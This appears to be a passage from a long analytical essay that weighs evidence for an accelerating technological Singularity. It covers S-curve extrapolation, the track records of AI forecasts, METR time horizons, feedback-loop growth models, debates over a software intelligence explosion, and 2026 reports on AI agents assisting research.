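Real computing has partly avoided this, because people bought so much more of it as it became cheaper that its share of the capital stock rose. But the example helps explain why output per hour in American manufacturing has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019, as better chips do not make steel cool faster or lorries arrive sooner.

Computing is also an unusual proxy for technology as a whole, because progress is much easier to sustain there than elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues estimated that each 1 per cent improvement in chips raises the amount of research needed for the next by about 0.2 per cent, compared with over 3 per cent for the economy as a whole. Research productivity fell so fast in the chip industry because companies invested heavily in it, as the returns were still good and nearly every other industry wanted better chips.

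When Adler asked the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler about Huebner's count, Drexler said he preferred to track separate capabilities, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. He observed that some had followed exponential trends and others had not. This approach avoids arguments about which inventions to count. It doesn't produce a single rate of progress, but such a rate may not exist.

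The best proxy depends on what kind of Singularity someone expects. If they expect it to come from progress speeding up in every field, the fairest test available is the productivity of the whole economy, which in the United States has not accelerated since 1947. If they expect it to come from superhuman machines, computing is a better guide, and slow progress in steelmaking or haircutting doesn't count against their prediction. Fast progress in computing would speed up progress in general only if computers began to do the work of the slower fields, so that fewer and fewer hours had to go into anything that improves by 1 per cent a year.

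## When can a past trend be trusted to continue?

A forecast based on trends in computing or the whole economy works only if past growth is a guide to future growth. Some believers in a Singularity have been very confident that it is. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 summary of this view, which he attributed to Kurzweil, among others. Its strong form holds that technological change follows smooth curves, so people can predict "with fair precision" when machines will cross thresholds such as artificial intelligence. The usual objection is that smooth growth tends to level off, often with little warning.

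### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

If a quantity X follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, its growth rate is

r(1 − X/K)

where r is the rate at which it would grow without a ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, X grows at 99 per cent of r. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, it still grows at 90 per cent of r.

Even small measurement errors can hide a difference like that. Suppose r is 35 per cent a year, so that X doubles about every two years, and someone already knows r exactly. When X is near 10 per cent of its ceiling, they measure it twice, two years apart, with a typical error of 5 per cent each time. The growth between the two measurements then has a typical error of about 7 per cent, or 3.5 percentage points a year. The true growth rate is 31.5 per cent, so their estimate, g, will typically lie between 28 and 35 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives the ceiling:

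K = X/(1 − g/r)

The ceiling is five times the present level if g is 28 per cent, but there is no ceiling if g is 35 per cent. Yet X will reach the inflexion point, at half its ceiling, in just over six years.

More measurements help only if we know the shape of the curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they are halfway to the ceiling, so even perfect data from the first half would not show where the ceiling is. The paper also tests an ordinary logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimating the ceiling 500 times from five noisy early measurements. The average estimate of 0.88 is weak evidence that the method works, because the test assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

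People who fit S-curves often make the opposite mistake and predict the end of growth too soon. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the inflexion point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. Modis's turning point likewise moved from 1990 to the 2020s.

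AI provides a recent example. A model's "time horizon" is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and put its inflexion point at 6 June 2025. On this fit, the time horizon could at most double from its mid-2025 level.

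Ge and colleagues' curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But they had chosen their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR had minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, so the comparison favoured their curve. Their forecast soon failed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, which would mean four doublings between June 2025 and November 2026. Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The failure of their own curve did show that a close fit is weak evidence for a forecast.

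### Chains of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new technology to take over when the old one's curve flattens. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) reports that Vinge made the same point in a 1995 lecture, describing successful technologies as "a superposition of saturating curves". Broderick wanted to believe this, but called extending a curve into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith".

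A second model by Ge and colleagues helps show what such a chain requires. It treats an AI system's ability as the product of several components, each with its own S-curve. If three components each improve by 20 per cent a year, their product grows by 73 per cent. When one levels off, growth falls to 44 per cent, and when a second does, to 20 per cent. Growth therefore slows if the set of components is fixed. It stays exponential only if a new component starts to improve rapidly each time an old one levels off, and it accelerates only if new components arrive more often than old ones level off, or improve faster than the old ones did.

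Their model divides AI into only two components: the basic language model, with an inflexion point in November 2024, and reasoning, or training models to work through problems step by step, with an inflexion point in June 2026. After that, they argued, exponential progress would need another breakthrough. But the time horizon was still doubling quickly in November 2026. Either reasoning had more room to improve than they thought or something new was driving progress, and we cannot determine which from the time horizon alone.

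A chain of technologies can continue only if a better technology is physically possible and someone pays for it while it still performs worse than the old one. For the trend to keep its pace, the new technology also has to arrive on time. If each new technology improves performance tenfold and the next takes over after ten years, performance doubles every three years. If the next takes over after fifteen years, the doubling time rises to four and a half years.

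Passenger transport became faster from horses to jet airliners, but the trend then stopped for economic reasons. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but it was expensive to run, and airlines retired it in 2003 without a replacement. Computing has made all four transitions between Kurzweil's five paradigms. These show that successors can appear, but four cases are too few to estimate how often one fails to. They are also a biased sample, because we are looking at computing partly because its trend continued.

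### The child and the giraffe

Alexander Chislenko thought this kind of selection explained much of the excitement about the Singularity. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he recalled that people had first watched the population explosion, which for a time followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, then to computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for the explosion of whichever quantity was fashionable, and people forgot that they had recently felt the same about another one.

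People choose which technologies to watch by how fast they are growing, which creates a selection effect. Suppose every technology grows by 40 per cent a year for one decade and by 2 per cent a year before and after, and a new one begins its fast decade every five years. Someone who always watches the fastest-growing technology will always see growth of 40 per cent a year. They may conclude that such growth is normal and lasting, although no technology grows that fast for more than ten years.

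Chislenko wrote that projecting a trend is "just a mental exercise" without some understanding of what drives the growth and what could stop it. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he went on doubling his height every five years. A typical boy is about 50 centimetres long at birth and 1.1 metres tall at five, so the trend fits his early childhood well. If it continued, he would be 2.2 metres tall at ten and reach a giraffe's five metres at about sixteen. Nobody would believe this forecast, because we have all seen adults. With a new technology, we have not seen where the growth stops, so we need to understand its causes and limits.

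Chislenko's observers change what they measure, from people to energy to rockets, whereas Kurzweil's graph measures computing power per dollar throughout, even as the machines change. Chislenko's objection therefore doesn't refute the computing trend, but it does weaken the claim that the trend represents progress in general, since people may have picked computing because it was growing so fast.

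He also expected people to lose interest in computing power and turn to new criteria, such as indicators of "cognitive strength". That was a good prediction, since METR's time horizons, first published in March 2025, have become one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress. They are more relevant to machine intelligence than chip prices are, but they too became popular while rising steeply.

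### Forecasts tested on held-back data

We can avoid some of this selection by choosing many technologies, hiding the later part of each record, and forecasting it from the earlier part. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. The best of the six formulas it compared was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

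Moore's law and Wright's law predicted past progress about equally well because the production of nearly every technology was growing exponentially. Their forecasts will differ once production stops growing so fast, as it eventually must, because progress will then slow if Wright's law is correct. Past errors give little help in choosing between them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

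Nagy and colleagues also found that errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times for 2030.

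Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that add up over time. If a typical shock has size 1, the expected squared error is

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes in the data and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from future shocks. The other, τ²/m, comes from having misjudged the trend, and it becomes the larger one as soon as the forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back. With five yearly changes, the typical error is nine times as large after 20 years as after one.

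The actual errors were somewhat larger than the formula predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs, but they grew with time much as it predicted. This is a success for extrapolation, because forecasters can say in advance how wrong they are likely to be. Computing is one of the harder technologies to forecast, because technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Transistor costs fell by about 40 per cent a year with typical shocks of roughly 25 per cent, while the cost of American milk fell by 2 per cent a year with shocks of about 2 per cent. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

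The test was still partly subject to Chislenko's selection effect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop.

These studies support extending an ordinary cost trend for ten or twenty years, with wide margins of error. They do not support Kurzweil's ever-shorter doubling times, which made him far too optimistic about the price of computing in 2023. They also do not support Hanson's jump to a new growth mode, which would break the existing trend.

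### How dated forecasts have done

Forecasts of superhuman machines have a poor record so far. Good gave only a better-than-even chance that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". Nobody did, but one miss at those odds doesn't prove that his judgement was bad.

Vinge named his dates, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A prediction that always places the event thirty years away can never be proved wrong. Vinge's window is still open, but more than four-fifths of it has passed. Broderick mentions two more specific predictions. A "2014 Club" of enthusiasts expected the Singularity on 13 May 2014, and Clemmensen suggested that people and machines linked by the internet might reach critical mass around 2006.

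Vinge may yet be right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. That would be a remarkable success for a forecast made 34 years earlier, but enthusiasts have proposed so many dates that one of them could turn out to be right by luck.

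Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, the public, company leaders, himself and "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. The table shows some of his results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the time horizon is the stricter version, based on tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

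| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 (median) | Had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
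| Todd: leading AI companies earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Probably too high |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on output or employment yet | Correct |

Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread percentage scores. He argues that, on the curve these scores follow, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

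The result depends on whose forecasts we count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Even *AI 2027*, a careful scenario published in 2025, overestimated the speed of progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace it described, later revised to about 75 per cent. Over these 18 months, most forecasters were too cautious about what AI systems could do, but they were right to expect little effect on the economy as a whole.

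### From two years to several decades

A trend can continue long enough to bear out a short-term forecast and still break down later. Broderick used the length of the largest known prime number as a sign of growing computer power. The record prime had 79 digits in 1951, about 379,000 in September 1996 and over two million in June 1999. Up to that point, its length had doubled every 3.3 years on average since 1951, but about every 13 months since 1996. An engineer told him there was nearly an 80 per cent chance of a three-million-digit prime by November 2001. A network of volunteers found one with four million digits that month. After that the record grew far more slowly, reaching 41 million digits in October 2024, so the average doubling time since 1999 was about six years.

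In 1999 for primes, and in early 2025 for AI, forecasters had to decide whether a recent acceleration would last. It did not last for primes but has so far for AI. *METR Time Horizons* argued, however, that AI progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for the new training methods. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon in METR's update at about a working week and its doubling time at 3.6 months.

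Eighteen months is long enough for this trend to double five times, whereas a technology whose cost falls by 10 per cent a year needs more than 30 years to halve its cost five times. That much growth is good evidence against a low ceiling, because reaching a ceiling depends on how far a quantity has grown rather than how long it took. But it doesn't show whether the trend will continue for another five doublings. On a logistic curve, a quantity five doublings below its ceiling still grows at 97 per cent of its initial rate. Some limits also depend on time. Spending on AI, for example, cannot keep multiplying for decades in a world economy that grows by 3 per cent a year.

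How much we should trust the trend therefore depends on how far we extend it. At the current pace, the time horizon would grow from a working week to a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 20 months. Errors in measuring the current horizon would have little effect on this estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could make the horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of growth. A return to the old doubling time of seven months would matter more, because the same growth would then take 40 months.

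If the current pace continued for ten years, AI systems would be completing tasks that would take one person about 200 million years. Nobody can say what such a task would be, so before then either the trend must end or the measure must stop being meaningful. The trend has held so far, which is good evidence about the next year or two but very weak evidence about 2045. Another year or two at this pace may still be enough for the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, if machines can take over AI research at a time horizon of a few months or a year, but nobody has established what time horizon that would require.

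## Would machines that help to improve machines make progress accelerate?

A known mechanism could justify a forecast of faster technological progress even if past trends show no sign of it, which is why Sandberg's suggestion of looking for feedback loops was a good one. Suppose a savings account has grown by 5 per cent a year for a decade, and the contract raises the rate to 10 per cent in January. A customer who has read the contract can predict faster growth, although nothing in the old balances shows it. But the customer has to know the new rate, not just that the account pays interest. Better machines certainly help people to build better machines, but it is difficult to determine how much they help.

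Sandberg compares many models of the Singularity with one equation:

dX/dt = gX^p

X is the level of technology, dX/dt is how fast it rises, and g is a constant. The exponent p measures how strongly existing technology speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of X takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the table, X starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later |
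|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | slower and slower |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | always the same |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | infinitely many by year 20 |

All three rows contain a feedback loop, but only the last one has shrinking doubling times. In Kremer's population model, p is 2.

Some economists accept only an exponent of p = 1. They argue that if p is below 1, knowledge must have started from nothing at a particular date, and if p is above 1, it will become infinite at a particular date. Sandberg answers that a formula can describe a few decades of growth well without holding for all time. He is right, and an exponent of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence.

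### Why Moravec expected a high exponent

In his model of computing, Kurzweil assumed that computing power, V, is proportional to knowledge, W. In a 1999 email that Kurzweil quotes in More and Kurzweil, Hans Moravec called this too pessimistic, because the gains from independent innovations multiply. If a better sorting method halves the work, a better processor design doubles the speed and a better circuit doubles the number of components, the computer becomes eight times as powerful. If each innovation counts as one unit of knowledge, V grows as e^W.

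What happens next depends on who does the research:

- If a fixed number of people work without help, W rises steadily and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law.
- If computers do all of it, W rises at the rate V. Then V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0.
- If people and computers both contribute, W rises at the rate 1 + V, and V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). This also becomes infinite at t = 0.

The third case looks like the first for a long time. Suppose people working alone would double computing power every two years. Fourteen years before the end, the combined curve is less than 1 per cent above a plain Moore's law. Three years before, it is 55 per cent above, and six months before, it is six times as high. Someone with decades of excellent data would have almost no warning, and could predict the explosion only by reasoning from the mechanism.

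Moravec and Kurzweil eventually agreed that V = e^W was too optimistic. New ideas often make old ones obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. But when Moravec weakened the assumption to V = e^(√W), the result still became infinite in finite time. The dividing line between growth that does this and growth that doesn't is very close to ordinary exponential growth. If the growth rate of X is 1 + ln X, then X = exp(e^t − 1), which is always finite. If it is 1 + (ln X)², then X = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite when t reaches π/2.

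Kurzweil preferred the finite version. Sandberg quotes him as finding an exponent above 1 "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds". His example was the internet, whose value to him did not double when the number of users doubled. He thought the value to each user grew with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so the value of the whole network grew as n log n rather than n².

That is a reasonable guess about networks, but Kurzweil acknowledged that his own model becomes infinite if spending on computing grows with knowledge. His doubts about infinite results are a good reason to expect the formula to fail as it approaches infinity, but not to think that p is 1 or less before then.

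### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published a more concrete model in 1985. Sandberg describes it as follows. Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the number of people fixed. Let R be the money spent on AI each year and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

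C′ = Rx and (ln x)′ = AC

The first equation means that money buys machine researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. C and x both start at 1, when machines first become about as capable as people. Solomonoff's constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so the original community would halve the price of computing every four years.

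Differentiating the first equation gives C″ = ACC′. Integrating that gives

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Growth therefore rises with the square of the community's size, and C becomes infinite after

T = (2/A) × arctan(√k)/√k, where k = 2R/A − 1

When k is negative, artanh(√−k)/√−k replaces the last fraction.

| R | Machine researchers a year's spending buys at starting prices | Years until C becomes infinite |
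|---|---|---|
| 1 | as many as the whole human community | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | a tenth as many | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | a hundredth as many | 21.4 |

Sandberg prints slightly different times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, but the difference is too small to matter. The budget has strikingly little effect, since cutting it to a hundredth makes the process less than five times as long. On the smallest budget, the community takes 15 years to double and another five to reach ten times its original size, and then becomes infinite within 14 months. If the price of computing had kept halving every four years, the community would be only 3.3 times its original size at that point.

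The weak part is the second equation, because it assumes that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips show that this is too optimistic. We can allow for the growing difficulty of research by dividing AC by x^β, where β is the percentage by which each 1 per cent improvement raises the research needed for the next. Once C is large, it then grows roughly according to the basic equation with

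p = 2/(1 + β)

The explosion still happens if β is below 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β give a p of about 1.7 for chips but less than 0.5 for the whole American economy, which is too low to sustain the explosion. So even if machines could do all the research, the outcome would depend on whether AI is as easy to keep improving as chips have been.

### Do the easy improvements come first?

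In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson described how people often imagine an intelligence explosion. An engineer redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, then uses its new intelligence to make the next 1 per cent improvement slightly faster. If the first step takes a month and the task never gets harder, infinitely many steps take only 101 months in total.

Hanson thought improving machines would get harder, because engineers make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so the benefit of extra schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had also made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because design problems got harder too.

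The last example is the most relevant because it involves a real feedback loop. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber to the Extropians list, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and test the next, and might not have been able to do so without them. He saw no reason to expect explosive instead of exponential growth. The history of the chip industry supports him, since the growth rate of the number of transistors did not rise even with better tools and many more researchers.

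Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in an essay that Hanson quoted to the list. He reasoned that if human-level computers take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling will take one year and the one after that six months, so their speed will become infinite after four years. Hanson asked why a larger research workforce had not already shortened the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that the example was only an illustration of positive feedback, and that he didn't expect the pattern to continue forever. But he insisted that once technology improves the minds doing the research, past human progress is no longer a reliable guide.

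In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that Moore's law was the work of human brains that ran at the same speed throughout, so it cannot show what researchers would achieve if their own minds sped up with every new chip. This is true, and it limits what Hanson can conclude from the chip industry, but it does not answer his main point that problems can become harder whoever is working on them. A faster mind helps only if its speed grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

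Hanson also objected on economic grounds, arguing in "Is a singularity just around the corner?" that explosive growth requires very high returns on almost every kind of investment. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save unless saving pays extremely well. With his standard values, investors demand a return of about 3 per cent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. For consumption per person to grow by 100 per cent a year, even the worst project anyone funds would have to return about 103 per cent a year.

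A few spectacular inventions would not make progress accelerate. Companies race to be first with a promising project, so they start it early, which uses up most of the extra profit. Other inputs also hold growth back. Hanson gave the example of electricity, where free generation would have had little effect at first because consumers paid mostly for transmission.

He did not rule out explosive growth. By his estimates, people devoted 13 per cent of the relevant capital to further investment in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. He extended the trend and found that the share would near 100 per cent around 2150. That date deserves little confidence because it comes from a line through four estimates, the first of which rests on "very crude" growth figures for two countries.

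Hanson's conditions are more useful than his date, and machines that could do almost any job might meet them. Sandberg describes another of Hanson's models from 1998, in which computers first help workers and then replace them as computers get cheaper. The economy then doubles in months, even though technology in the model doesn't improve any faster.

### Fast minds and slow experiments

Max More had different doubts in 1998. He expected human-level AI, but not a quick jump from there to superintelligence. He argued that human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not worked out how to make anyone much smarter. AI researchers might think faster, but they would still need to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. He thought that a few such AIs would make little difference, while millions would bring a "Surge, not a Singularity".

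He returned to this in More and Kurzweil (2002), drawing on his experience advising businesses. Projects to introduce customer-management software often failed even though the software worked, because companies did not change their procedures or their employees' incentives. Programming tools were also improving slowly. He expected the slower parts of technology and society to hold back the faster ones, and thought this might delay the transition by a couple of years to 20 years.

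Kurzweil agreed that some things advance faster than others but denied that the slow ones hold back the fast ones. He wrote that some people still ploughed with oxen and that this had not appreciably slowed Intel down. He expected companies that could not adapt to lose to those that could. He also thought programming was improving exponentially, with productivity doubling about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year.

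The oxen example works only because Intel does not need oxen. Anything chip design does need can slow it down. Suppose nine-tenths of the time in a research project is spent thinking and one-tenth waiting for experiments. If machines think 1,000 times as fast, the project finishes just under ten times as fast, and no further increase in thinking speed will get it past ten. Programming could impose a similar limit. By Kurzweil's own figure, programming productivity takes six years to double, so if progress in AI needs better programs as well as better processors, cheap processors alone will not double the pace of research every year.

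Faster thinking could still reduce the time spent waiting for experimental results, for instance if researchers learned to choose better experiments or get the same information from smaller ones. How much time this could save depends on the field. Software experiments, unlike drug trials, are limited only by computing time.

### Measuring the returns to AI research

An explosion therefore seems most likely to start in AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and these would improve the software further.

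Eth and Davidson measure the strength of this loop with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1. This is the basic equation with p = 2 − 1/r.

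The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 13-fold improvement in a year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 46-fold improvement in a year |
| 1 | the same | 4,096-fold improvement in a year |
| 2 | 0.71 times | infinite after 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | infinite after 2.7 months |

Physical limits would eventually stop progress in the last two cases, but Eth and Davidson see no reason why those limits should lie only slightly above human ability. In the first two cases the loop is too weak to explode, but there could still be a year of very fast progress before it slows.

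We can estimate r before AI systems do all the research, because people have been improving the software for years. To do so, we divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For programs that recognise images, the research group Epoch found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Measuring effort by the number of researchers, it estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

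Forethought then adjusts these figures. Ways of improving a model after its main training could double r, and so could new abilities that efficiency figures miss. These adjustments bring the best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the measurements come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments this allowed. Researchers with a fixed number of chips couldn't run those extra experiments, so Eth and Davidson reduce their estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

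That range includes values at which progress would fizzle out and values at which it would explode. The result also depends more on the adjustments than on the measurements, and the adjustments are mostly judgement. If the true correction for fixed computing power is twice as large as Eth and Davidson assume, an explosion driven by software alone becomes unlikely. They call such an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way, which seems fair.

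Researchers have ways to cope with a shortage of computing power. More efficient software makes each experiment need less of it, and small experiments can teach researchers a lot. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training a new model can take months, but this need not stop the process. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers can cut the training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model.

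In practice, AI companies would also keep buying more chips, so a feedback loop too weak to produce explosive progress through software alone might still do so with more and better hardware.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified such strong assumptions about growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives five reasons for doubt:

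1. Sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, so it requires extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
4. Growth meets physical limits, such as the energy that a chip can take without overheating.
5. Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the number r already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. An explosion requires only that the research workforce grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad is right that even a slow fall in productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement, so r could start above 1 and drop below it. But that would end an explosion that had already begun, possibly after it had caused large changes.

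Thorstad bases his fifth reason on a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement. He also notes that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

This argument depends heavily on the scale used. Elo points measure players' strength in chess and Go, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invited believers to suggest a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published the year after his article, is one. Its growth does not settle the question, because the computing power used to train the models also grew exponentially. The relevant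 measure for an intelligence explosion is how much improvements in software speed up AI research, which neither Elo points nor transistor counts capture.

Thorstad is more convincing about the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a more intelligent designer can always build a proportionately more intelligent machine. Chalmers's evidence was the gap between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person. As Thorstad says, this is one example from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It cannot show that the returns to intelligence stay high through many generations of machines.

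Davidson and a co-author have since replied to the critics by distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They think a weaker burst of progress would be nearly as worrying for safety as a full explosion, and that the objections to it are much less persuasive. They also defend the strong version with a new mathematical model and evidence on progress in machine learning. The distinction is useful because much of Thorstad's argument concerns growth that continues until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

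A reader of Eth and Davidson's draft questioned the assumption that twice as much computing power gives twice as many useful AI researchers. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, and five copies of a chatbot may not have ideas five times as good. One author replied that a company would do better by copying its best engineer than by hiring more people, because new hires would be less and less talented as the pool ran out. The copies could also learn different specialities. The reader agreed that this would work for a few copies but expected a company of identical engineers to suffer from groupthink. If so, the workforce in Eth and Davidson's model grows more slowly than the number of copies, and p is lower than their formula gives.

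### What AI agents did for research in 2026

AI systems have begun to do some of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own, up from less than one before June.

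A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated how often agents finish a task without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the results were as follows:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

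The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

These are remarkable gains for seven months, but the share of tasks that agents finish doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. Suppose that research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and that people spent no time on the ones agents completed. Finishing 46 per cent of them would let the same staff do 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as much. If half the time on each project were spent waiting for experiments that agents cannot shorten, the whole project would go only 1.3 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because agents can also run experiments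 that nobody would have had time for, or lower, because people have to explain tasks to agents and check the results.

OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind its figures. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents did very little high-level planning. Each researcher was running more experiments than ever, but researchers also had much more computing power. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents, and OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much work by agents produces 3.1 times as much science.

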